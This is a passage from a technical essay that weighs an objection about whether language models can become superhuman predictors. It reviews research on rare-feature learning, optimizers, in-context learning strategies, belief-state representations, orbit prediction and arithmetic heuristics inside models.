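At width 2, the network uses its second place for a weak feature of the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. The rare task needs only one feature, and the network would learn it easily if it trained on nothing else. But replacing the weak common feature with the rare one would raise the average error by 0.099 through the loss of the first and lower it by only 0.040 through the gain of the second. At width 3, the network learns all three features. It would also learn the rare feature at width 2 if the rare task made up 3 percent of the examples, because that feature would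 then reduce the average error by 0.120, compared with 0.097 for the weak common one.

Gradient descent can't get around this by learning the rare feature a little at a time. Imagine that the network turns one of its directions slightly, by an angle θ, away from the weakest common feature and towards the rare one. Huang and colleagues show that the average error changes by

(*u*_common − *u*_rare) × sin²θ

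where *u*_common and *u*_rare are the two utilities. With the numbers in the table, this is 0.059 × sin²θ, which is positive for even the smallest turn. Training on the whole mixture therefore turns the direction back. If the rare feature had the higher utility, every small turn towards it would lower the error, and the network would go on turning until it had replaced the common feature. A rare feature survives only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature that the network would otherwise keep.

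Huang and colleagues checked the theorem by training networks of many widths on mixtures of 32 tasks. The networks learned the tasks that the utilities predicted they would learn and missed the others. Ten times more training made almost no difference. In runs of a million steps, a network's error on tasks that didn't fit within its capacity stayed near the error from always predicting the average.

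They also varied the number of features that the tasks needed. Capturing 90 percent of the signal took about twelve features for the rarest task and about two for the most common. Frequency alone no longer determined the order of learning. The networks learned the third feature of the rarest task before some minor features of more common tasks, because that third feature had higher utility. In this theory, a complex task is at a disadvantage because its signal is spread over many features, each with low utility.

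This is good support for premise 4, as long as the network's size is fixed. A small network can have room for a rare skill and get examples of it throughout training, yet never learn it. However, the theorem isn't specific to superhuman skills. A network that is too small would also miss a rare skill that any child has, and it would learn a superhuman one if the utility were high enough.

### Learning and forgetting

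The theorem describes where training ends up. To explain how a network gets there, Huang and colleagues looked at interference, in which updates from common examples overwrite what the network learned from rare ones.

Their simplest case is a single neuron that can point in any direction. One direction solves the common task completely, and a perpendicular direction solves the rare task. An example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards the rare direction, and each example of the common task turns it back. If η is the size of each training step, then after *G* common examples the neuron keeps about

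e^(−2ηG)

of the turn. With η at 0.01, about 13 percent is left after 100 common examples and less than a hundredth of a percent after 500. When the next rare example arrives, the neuron has to start again. Add a second neuron, and each can settle on one task.

Wider networks escape this cycle because they can finish learning the common tasks. Once a network predicts the common examples accurately, those examples produce small errors and therefore small updates. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of these updates is at most proportional to the square root of the remaining error on the common tasks, so making that error a hundred times smaller makes the limit ten times smaller. The network can then keep what it learned from one rare example until it sees the next, and improve on it.

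In one experiment, researchers repeatedly withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then gave the network one batch with enough rare examples to make up for the gap. Every network saw the rare task equally often overall. The narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost nearly all of it by the next one. The wide networks kept most of what they learned and gradually mastered the task. Networks of medium width succeeded only when the gaps were short.

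In the theory's regression tasks, unlike in text prediction, the right answer follows exactly from the input, so a network that has learned the common tasks makes no errors on them and its weights stop changing. Text has an irreducible loss. Even the optimal predictor gives "sneezed" a low probability after "door and", and when such unlikely words appear, they would keep pushing the weights. These pushes cancel out on average but never stop, so a larger language model might still forget rare examples even after it had learned everything common. We would need experiments on real text to find out whether it does.

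### Rare tasks planted in real text

Huang and colleagues ran these experiments with OLMo, a family of openly published language models. They trained models of five sizes, from roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. Counting how often a natural skill helps in text is difficult, so they invented two tasks and inserted examples at the start of some training passages.

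For both tasks, Huang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each comparison example has two of these tokens followed by a label showing whether the first token's number is smaller. In "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" is the label for true. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. They trained the models on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half, so memorising pairs wasn't enough to pass.

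The planted tasks ranged in frequency from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared in every ten batches, or about 5,000 in the whole run, among 210 billion other tokens.

Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones, on both training and unseen pairs. Models also learned the comparison task earlier when it was more frequent. Huang and colleagues compared progress on this task with progress on two similar tasks that occur naturally in the training text: predicting a larger number after "it has increased from" and adding two numbers below 100. The models learned the three tasks in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent.

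Huang and colleagues also compared the models at equal loss on ordinary text. When the comparison task made up between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the text, a model's loss on ordinary text almost determined its loss on the task, whatever its size. Larger models reached the same losses with less training. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models kept up at first but then stopped improving on the task, one size after another, while their loss on ordinary text kept falling. Two models can therefore have the same average loss although only the larger one has learned a rare skill. At this frequency, larger models also did better on the task than smaller ones that had used the same amount of computation.

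The average loss can keep falling without any progress on a rare task, as critics say. But in these runs, that happened to models that were too small, and a larger model did make progress even though its average loss was no better.

Forgetting mattered in the real models too. When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models learned the comparison task less well, even though the total was the same. With smaller gaps, the results were almost the same as with one example in every batch.

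They then measured whether updates from ordinary text interfered with the task. For the neurons most involved in comparisons, they calculated the weight change that would most help the task and compared its direction with that of the update the model received. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. In batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 for the model with a billion parameters and 0.04 for the one with 300 million, though the second figure varied a lot from batch to batch. For the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity fluctuated widely.

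The part of the update that came from ordinary text helps explain why. Its similarity to the task's direction averaged almost exactly zero in the billion-parameter model and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, where the standard deviation was nearly as large. Ordinary text kept pushing the small model back and forth along the direction that comparisons depended on, which overwhelmed the task's own signal.

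Cosine similarity measures direction but not size. The theory predicts that updates from common examples become weak in a large network, while these measurements show that they mostly point in other directions. This also reduces interference, and may matter more for text, where the updates can't shrink to zero. But the experiment therefore supports the general conclusion better than the particular mechanism in the proof.

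The large models had learned the order of the 100 tokens rather than just storing the answers. Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer that represented a token's place in the order. When they replaced one token's position along that direction with another's, the model's answer changed to match in 96 percent of cases. They suggest that larger models learn such a general rule by first retaining individual examples long enough to combine them. If they are right, remembering rare examples is part of what lets a model generalize from them.

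Huang and colleagues tested only models much smaller than today's largest. They didn't train any for much longer than usual for their size, or test task frequencies below the range at which OLMo learns natural tasks. They present their account as one of several possible explanations. Others are that larger networks can represent more, or that they learn more from each example.

### How the optimizer changes the threshold

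The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects how much a network learns from rare examples. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients still move a useful distance.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, using gradient descent and Adam in separate runs. They sorted the words by frequency into groups that each covered a tenth of the text. The model improved on all the groups with Adam, but made little or no progress on the rarest words with gradient descent.

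They explain the difference with a simple case in which each word has a weight of its own. Suppose that a word makes up a share *f* of the text and that its weight is a distance *w* from the right value. After *t* steps of size *s*, gradient descent leaves a distance of

*w* × (1 − *s f*)^*t*

Training becomes unstable if the step size is much larger than 1/*f*, where *f* is the frequency of the most common word. If that word makes up 5 percent of the text, the step size can be about 20. The word's weight then reaches the correct value in one step, but the weight for a word that occurs once in a million tokens takes about 35,000 steps to get halfway. If the training method uses only the sign of each gradient, as Adam roughly does, the frequency cancels out and both weights move equally fast.

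Kunstner and colleagues found the same problem with images. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits that had about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, so the rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. The difference persisted when every step used all the data, so it can't be due to rare classes missing from some batches. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that rare classes are the only reason for Adam's advantage.

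Premise 4 would be much stronger if developers used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. With Adam, a rare word's small share of the loss need not make it slow to learn. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, which helps a rare word because the output layer has weights that mostly concern that word. It doesn't give the same help to a rare skill that shares its weights with common text, because the common text determines the typical size of those weights' gradients. Huang and colleagues trained their regression networks with Adam, and the narrow ones still forgot the rare tasks.

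The advantage may also depend on how quickly frequencies fall. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a model that predicts each word from the one before it. The sign-only method copes better with a growing vocabulary than gradient descent if the frequency of the *k*th most common word is proportional to 1/*k*, as it roughly is in natural language (Zipf's law). If frequencies fall faster, the sign-only method does worse. In the quantization model, the frequencies of skills fall faster, as 1/*k*^1.34. The bigram model has no skills beyond pairs of words, so this is only a reason to be cautious about applying results about rare words to rare skills.

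A newer optimizer called Muon does more to help networks learn rare examples. The gradient for a table of weights combines many directions, some of which are much larger because they come from common patterns. Muon makes them all the same size before each step. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), networks learned facts about items that ranged from common to rare. With Muon, they were good at the rare items after 2,000 steps and nearly perfect after 5,000. With Adam, they remained worse at rare items than at common ones. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which a simplified form of Muon learned the main and minor patterns in the data at similar rates, while gradient descent learned the main ones first.

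How rare something can be before a network fails to learn it therefore depends partly on engineering. But these experiments concern words and facts, and a network that recalls rare facts better isn't necessarily better at rare inferences.

### What scale can and can't buy

A wider network also keeps features with lower utility, so it can keep rarer ones. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for any particular network but not as a permanent limit. A skill could have been too rare for the models of 2020 to learn but not for models a hundred times larger.

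In the quantization model, lowering the threshold to include skills a thousand times rarer requires a network about 170 times larger and a thousand times more text. The amount of text may therefore become the tighter limit. Even Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would contain only about 15 examples of a skill needed for one token in a trillion, however large the network.

Developers can also change the mixture of training text. Huang and colleagues point out that making a task more frequent may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* describes a small trial of this idea. The researchers estimated when the loss on each token would drop, and gave the model more of the passages whose tokens were about to reach that point. The model's loss on ordinary text then fell 11 percent faster. Developers could apply this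 to scientific papers without knowing how to predict the results themselves, because the papers already report them. They would only have to include more of the passages that do.

Difficulty can slow learning even when a task isn't rare. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* also reports an experiment in which a small transformer learned to work out arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, with each answer reduced to its remainder after division by 23. It learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, and the longest remained much harder throughout 400,000 steps. Frequency can't explain this order, because all ten lengths were equally common in the training data.

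Modular addition was also much harder for the models to learn than comparison, the other OLMo task. Only the larger models learned to add unseen pairs, and only at the higher frequencies. Huang and colleagues showed how the relevant features grow with model size using a frequency of 7.8 × 10⁻³ for addition, more than 3,000 times the 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ they used for comparison.

The usefulness of partial knowledge may explain much of this. In the comparison task, a network that knows only the first token's number can guess the label from how large that number is. A number like 90 is larger than most others, and guessing this way is right about 75 percent of the time. In modular addition, the first number alone is useless, because every sum remains equally likely until the network also knows the second. Parities have the same property, but modular addition combines only two unknown numbers, few enough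 for a large network to learn from frequent examples.

The theorem about utilities doesn't cover this obstacle, because it assumes that each feature lowers the error by a fixed amount, whichever other features the network has. In this theory, a complex task has many features that each help a little, so a wider network can add them one at a time. If predicting the results of experiments better than any scientist takes many separate insights of this kind, the theory gives good reason to expect larger networks to gain them in order of utility. If it instead takes a scientific theory whose parts help only together, each part has zero utility on its own, so extra width is no reason to expect a network to keep that part.

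No experiment described here included a task beyond human ability. Anyone who knew the secret numbers could compare or add them at once, and could work out the arithmetic expressions with a pencil. These tasks tested whether networks can learn something simple from very few examples, and large ones often can. A test of superhuman inference would need answers that researchers can check but that no person could work out from the context. It would also need the same control over how often the task appears and how large the model is.

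## What networks learn when the optimal predictor is known

Premise 2 of the objection is that real models stay far from the optimum. Nobody can check this directly for text, because the optimal predictor's probabilities are impossible to compute. But researchers who generate their own training data can compute the optimal prediction for every input. They can then measure how far a trained network's predictions are from the optimum and, if they fall short, find out what the network does instead.

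### Two ways to guess a rule

Much of this work uses linear regression from examples. In the simplest form, a rule is a single number *w* that turns an input *x* into the output *w* × *x* plus random noise. A network is given a series of inputs and outputs that all follow one rule, then predicts the output for the next input without being shown *w*. Before training, the researchers draw a fixed list of rules at random, and every training series uses a rule from that list.

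The optimal predictor for such data considers only the rules on the list. It gives each rule *w*ᵢ a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(*y* − *w*ᵢ*x*)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. Its estimate is the weighted average of the rules. Call it the memorising predictor, since it has to store the whole list.

Ridge regression has no list. It assumes that *w* could be any number, with numbers near zero more likely than large ones, and estimates

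*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + σ²)

This would be the optimal method if every series used a newly drawn rule.

Suppose the list contains only the rules 0 and 2, σ² is 0.25, and the first example has input 1 and output 1.3. The memorising predictor gives the rule 2 a weight of about 92 percent and estimates *w* at 1.83, while ridge regression estimates it at 1.04. If the true rule is 2, the memorising predictor is already close. But if the true rule isn't on the list, such as 1, ridge regression will get closer to it as examples accumulate, while the memorising predictor will still give weight only to 0 and 2.

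### Networks that miss the optimum

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to minimize squared prediction error on a version of this task with eight numbers per rule and up to 16 examples per series. They varied the length of the list, which they call task diversity, and compared each network with both methods.

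With up to about 64 rules, the networks matched the memorising predictor and did badly on rules outside the list. With longer lists, they departed from the optimum and did much better on new rules. Up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, training on more examples of the same rules moved a network towards the memorising predictor. Above that threshold, it moved the network towards ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss. These networks had plenty of opportunity to learn the list, since a standard run with 32,768 rules included about 4,000 series for each.

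Raventós and colleagues tested two possible explanations. They trained a smaller network for four times as long to see whether the networks had needed more time, but its threshold did not change. They also built a memorising predictor that blurs each rule into a cloud of similar ones, to test whether the networks had memorised the list imprecisely. Even with the amount of blur that worked best on new rules, this predictor did worse on them than the networks did.

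These networks support premise 2, because they stayed away from the optimum for their training data. But they used a general method rather than shallow heuristics, and that method also works for rules they had never seen, where the optimal predictor for the training data fails. So we can't conclude that a network is shallow just because what it computes is far from the optimum.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

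Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed networks through training. Their transformers had two layers and a much lower threshold. With lists of up to 128 rules, the finished networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. With 16 to 128 rules, though, the networks first moved towards ridge regression, and their error on new rules fell. Then they moved to the memorising predictor, and that error rose again.

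Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with a result from Bayesian statistics. After *n* examples, the odds in favour of the memorising solution are roughly

log odds ≈ *n* × (loss gap) − log *n* × (complexity gap)

The loss gap is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is. The complexity gap is how many more effective parameters that solution needs. The researchers estimate this from how much the loss rises when they slightly disturb a network's weights. Because *n* grows faster than log *n*, the complexity gap matters more at first, but the loss gap eventually outweighs it.

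If the loss gap is 0.01 and the complexity gap is 50, the odds favour the simpler solution until about 55,000 examples and the memorising solution after that. With a longer list, ridge regression is nearly as good as memorising, so the loss gap is smaller. If the loss gap is 0.001, the switch comes at about 670,000 examples.

The measurements mostly fit this account. The loss gap shrank as the list grew, and the complexity of the memorising networks rose past that of ridge regression at around the list lengths where the detour began. However, their complexity stopped rising once the list exceeded 32 rules, which surprised the researchers and may mean that the networks had only partly memorised the rules. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so Carroll and colleagues use the formula only to predict the general pattern. The formula implies that every network should eventually move away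 from ridge regression. Networks above the threshold never did, and the researchers could not establish whether they lacked capacity, training time or something else.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into numerical predictions. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. In each, they treat the network's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor *M* and a general predictor *G*:

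output = σ(η) × *M* + (1 − σ(η)) × *G*

η = γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − log 2 × (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns η into a weight between 0 and 1. *N* is the amount of training, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. The researchers estimate the complexities of the two predictors, *K*_M and *K*_G, by compressing the code and data each one needs. The memorising predictor's data include the whole list, so its complexity grows with the list. The constants α and γ determine how quickly training favours the lower loss, and β determines how heavily complexity counts. The researchers fit all three to the networks' outputs.

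For each task setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only these three constants across 11 training runs. The formula closely reproduced the networks' outputs, including for list lengths and amounts of training left out of the fit. In regression, it accounted for 97 percent of the variation on average. It also fitted networks of different widths. Wider networks memorised more and their fitted β was lower, which suggests that complexity matters less in a larger network.

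According to the formula, the time before a network starts memorising grows faster than the length of the list, because a longer list makes memorising more complex and also reduces its advantage over the general method. This disagrees with what Raventós and colleagues reported about networks above the threshold. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with very long lists. They add that if the two predictors become similar enough, the time may approach infinity, and a network would then keep the general method however long it trained.

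A close fit with three constants is impressive, but the researchers already knew which two predictors to compare. The formula predicts how a network will divide its output between known strategies, and nobody can list the strategies for text.

### Why a network keeps the simpler method

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, help explain why some networks stop using the general method and others keep it. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The training data came from a fixed list of Markov chains, each of which is a set of probabilities for what follows each symbol.

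The networks used four strategies at different times. In two, a network predicts from the current sequence alone, either from how often each symbol has appeared or, more accurately, from which symbols have followed the current symbol. In the other two, it uses the same kinds of statistics to recognise a chain from the list, then recalls that chain's probabilities. Every network began by using how often each symbol had appeared. Its next strategy depended on the length of the list.

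| Chains on the list | What the network does next |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 94 | Learns to recognise the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns which symbol follows which, then later turns to recognising chains |
| More than about 7,000 | Learns which symbol follows which and keeps using it |

The threshold at 94 comes from competition between two strategies in the network. The one that predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and larger updates, so the other stops developing. Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing the part of the network that learns which symbol follows which, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

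The threshold of 7,000 chains is an extrapolation. The networks took longer to turn to memorising as the list grew, and the trend suggests that above about 7,000 chains they never would. A separate estimate, based on the falling share of chains that networks memorised, puts the threshold at about 5,000. The threshold seems to come from limited capacity. In a stripped-down network, removing one layer from the part that recalls a chain's probabilities made the threshold ten times lower.

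A network may therefore miss the optimum because it hasn't trained for long enough or because it lacks the capacity to represent it. Premise 2 covers both cases, but only a limit on capacity would permanently prevent a given network from reaching the optimum.

### Networks that come close to the optimum

In the experiments so far, the optimum depends on memorising a list. If every training sequence comes from a newly drawn source, there is no list to memorise, and a general method is optimal. Networks can come very close to this optimum.

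In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compared transformers with a predictor they call informed Bayes. It is given the possible kinds of source and how likely each is, but it infers the details of the current source from the sequence. No predictor with access only to the sequence has a lower expected loss.

Feder and Urbanke's hardest test used 16 labels, each standing for a pair of hidden values. One value had two possibilities and the other had eight, and they changed over time independently. A predictor that knows which pair each label stands for can learn about the two values separately, which takes far less data than learning about 16 unrelated labels. But the assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence, and there are about 21 trillion possible assignments, though many are equivalent. The table shows each predictor's loss after 1,024 tokens, in bits,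 minus the loss of a predictor that knew the source exactly. Feder and Urbanke report two runs for each network.

| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per token) |
| --- | --- |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Informed Bayes | 0.038 |

The smaller networks did slightly worse than a method that ignores the hidden structure, while the larger ones eliminated nearly all of the avoidable loss. The experiment varied size and training together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

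The task also comes close to testing superhuman inference. The researchers could compute the right answer, but a person reading the sequence once probably could not work out the pairs unaided. However, nobody tested people on it, and it has little in common with predicting the result of an experiment.

The networks also matched informed Bayes where it fails. In a simpler version of the experiment, Feder and Urbanke kept the assignment of labels the same throughout training, then shuffled it for the test. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes still had an extra loss of 2.299 bits per token in one version of this test, and the transformer had 2.309. Neither could represent the new arrangement, because nothing like it occurred in training. This differs from the result of Raventós and colleagues, whose networks did better on new rules than the optimal predictor for their training data.

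Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that similar losses don't prove that a network works out the probabilities as informed Bayes does. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside networks for the quantities that an optimal predictor needs. They generated data from sources with a few hidden states. An observer can't see which state the source is in, but can give each state a probability based on the tokens so far. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

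One of their examples is a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who doesn't know where in this cycle the sequence starts should consider 0 and 1 equally likely. If the first two digits are 1 and 0, the third is still equally likely to be either, but the observer now knows that it isn't the random one. If the third digit is 1, the random digit must come next, so the probability of a 0 is one half. An observer who remembered only that 1 would put the probability of a 0 at two thirds. A predictor therefore has to keep information that makes no difference to the next token, because it may matter for a later one.

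Shai and colleagues tested whether networks keep such information. In one dataset, two random binary digits are followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. The source has five hidden states, but an optimal observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. They recorded the network's internal activity on every possible input and fitted a linear map that recovered the correct belief states well from this activity. The distances between the network's internal versions of the belief states closely matched the true distances (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (0.31).

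For another source, the correct belief states form a fractal, and the same fractal gradually appeared in the network's activity during training. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so it wasn't just an artifact of their method.

These results make precise Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text can take more than writing it. Even an observer who knows exactly how a source works has to infer its current state, which the source never has to do. Shai and colleagues note that predicting data usually requires a much larger mechanism than generating it. Their networks learned the larger mechanism, at least well enough to represent its belief states. The researchers didn't test whether the networks update these beliefs as Bayesian inference requires.

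### Equal loss and different behaviour

Networks with no excess loss may still differ from one another on unfamiliar input. The average loss weights each input by how often it occurs, so it doesn't constrain what a network does with inputs that never occur. For those inputs, the data don't even define a true probability for the optimal predictor to match.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a small artificial language whose strings, such as "aabb", follow two rules. Each string has equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They trained a transformer on the language and then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which already break the second rule. The transformer could still satisfy the first rule by adding two *b*s. It completed 43.7 percent of such prompts with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s.

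They then trained two more networks with an additional objective that rewarded one for following the first rule on these prompts and the other for breaking it. All three networks reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but followed the rule at very different rates, so the loss can't explain the 43.7 percent. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to the network's inductive biases, the tendencies of its design and training to produce some solutions rather than others. This fits the trade-off between loss and complexity, in which two solutions with the same loss can differ only in complexity.

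The problem remains even if every input has some chance of occurring. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can come as close as we like to the true distribution and still lack an ability that distribution has. The ability they consider is learning a task from examples in the prompt. Long prompts in exactly the right format are very rare, so a model can get every one of them wrong with almost no effect on its loss.

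The proof constructs such a model by hand and doesn't show that training would produce one. But the result matters to both sides of the dispute, because it means that getting close to the irreducible loss wouldn't prove a model had become superhuman at science, and that a model with more excess loss might still be better at it.

### From toy tasks to text

It isn't clear which of these experiments text resembles. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure its diversity. Some text is like a fixed list, since thousands of documents repeat that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. Other text is more like a newly drawn source, such as a report by an unfamiliar writer about an experiment nobody had done before. We should therefore expect language models to memorise some things and learn general methods for others, but we can't work out the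 proportion from the toy tasks. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with informed Bayes to fail if the training data aren't new draws from a stable family of sources.

The optimal predictors in the toy tasks are also small enough for the networks to learn. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. For natural language, they expect the belief states to need more dimensions than a network has, so a real model would have to compress them, and nobody yet knows what it would leave out. The toy results show that gradient descent can find an optimal method when that method fits in the network and can be learned step by step, but much of what is needed to predict text may meet neither condition.

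The networks in these experiments also had little else to learn. Every sequence with hidden pairs gave them practice at finding pairs, whereas a hard token in a language model's training data is one among millions of ordinary ones. The tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted into real text are a better guide to how hard tokens compete with ordinary ones during training, although those tasks were much easier.

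The trade-off itself may carry over better, at least in outline. It favours a simple method that covers many cases over a long list of separate ones, provided the list reduces the loss only slightly more. A theory of a disease is shorter than a record of every patient who had it, so training might favour the theory if enough varied cases depend on it. The habits and errors of individual writers are more like a long list, so a network would learn them late, or only if it were large. But Carroll and colleagues mention networks that move in the opposite direction from the ones described here, first memorising sums and later switching to a simpler general method with the same loss. Their formula doesn't explain this unless they add smaller terms that they had left out.

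These formulas also measure how simple a solution is once found, not how hard it is to find. Ridge regression is simple, and the networks found it early. A method for factoring large numbers might also be short once written down, but a partly correct method would do practically no better than guessing. The formulas compare solutions that a network can already reach, so they don't show whether gradient descent would find a theory that no scientist has thought of.

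## Heuristics, copied reasoning and general algorithms inside trained models

It is easier to test whether a network finds a theory that scientists already have. A network that predicts well without finding the theory would support premise 3 of the objection, that shallow heuristics are enough to reach the loss of real models. Researchers have run such a test on planetary orbits. Others have looked inside language models to see how they do arithmetic, recall facts and write verse.

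### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems, divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network predicted positions much as a language model predicts words. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

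According to Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that already relied on this law should need very few examples to learn to output the force. They showed the network 1 percent of the forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't contain the distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

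Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, cites this experiment and compares language models to ancient astronomers, who kept adding circles upon circles to match the observed motions of the planets and never found the law behind them.

The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict orbits accurately without Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network used shallow heuristics. The simulated planets didn't attract one another, so each moved in an ellipse around its sun. Johannes Kepler described such orbits decades before Newton explained them, and his description is enough to predict them. A light planet's mass also barely affects its path, so the network could predict the path well without tracking the mass, even though the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. They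 also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer might be using Kepler's method. They trained networks on elliptical orbits, with exact coordinates instead of tokens, and varied how many past positions a network could see. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. They then checked how well a linear map could recover various quantities from the network's internal activity.

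| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions (R²) | Network sees 100 positions (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context had learned to fit an ellipse and made better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its ability to average over a hundred points, which reduces the effect of noise. Learning Newton's method would therefore have made its predictions worse.

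They also found a flaw in how the original network represented positions. Each of the 7,000 tokens for a coordinate started out unrelated to its neighbours, and even after 20 billion tokens of training the network had learned only roughly which positions were close together, so it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. In a simpler test, dividing each coordinate into fewer, larger intervals greatly improved the network's map of positions. Liu and colleagues' method can detect only the quantities they thought to look for, so it doesn't prove that a network calculates forces or ellipses as a physicist would.

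Fitting an ellipse captures a real regularity and works for any planet that orbits alone, so it isn't shallow in the way the objection requires. It fails for tides, falling apples and planets that pull strongly on each other. A network that had to predict all of these would gain more from a single law that covers them. Text describes the consequences of gravity in thousands of situations, so a network trained on text gains more from learning the deeper theory than one trained on a table of orbits.

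However, a model can learn a theory from text and still not use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the missing values. They didn't tell the models that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law. The test was small, with only five solar systems.

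Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves of Othello, a board game in which each move can change the colour of several pieces. The networks' top predictions were legal more than 99 percent of the time. When the researchers trained one type of network further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal, so it seems to have kept mainly what it needed to predict the next move. But the networks had still learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves. A transformer first trained to predict moves could then be trained to tell which colour had more pieces with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch.

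### Arithmetic by many small rules

An older study of ordinary language models supports premise 3 more directly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps. To find the neurons that mattered, they replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the answers changed. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the right answers.

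Nearly all of these neurons followed rules that a person could recognise. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but several combined can. Suppose one rule raises the probability of numbers from 150 to 180, another does so for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

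Nikankin and colleagues confirmed that the models depended on these rules by switching off the neurons for individual rules. Llama3-8B, which had got about 95 percent of the chosen problems right, lost an average of 29 percentage points of accuracy on problems covered by the disabled rule, and less on other problems. The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training. About a sixth of the way through, when it could first do arithmetic well, the rules already accounted for most of its accuracy. After that, the model added to the rules and refined them but never replaced them with a general method.

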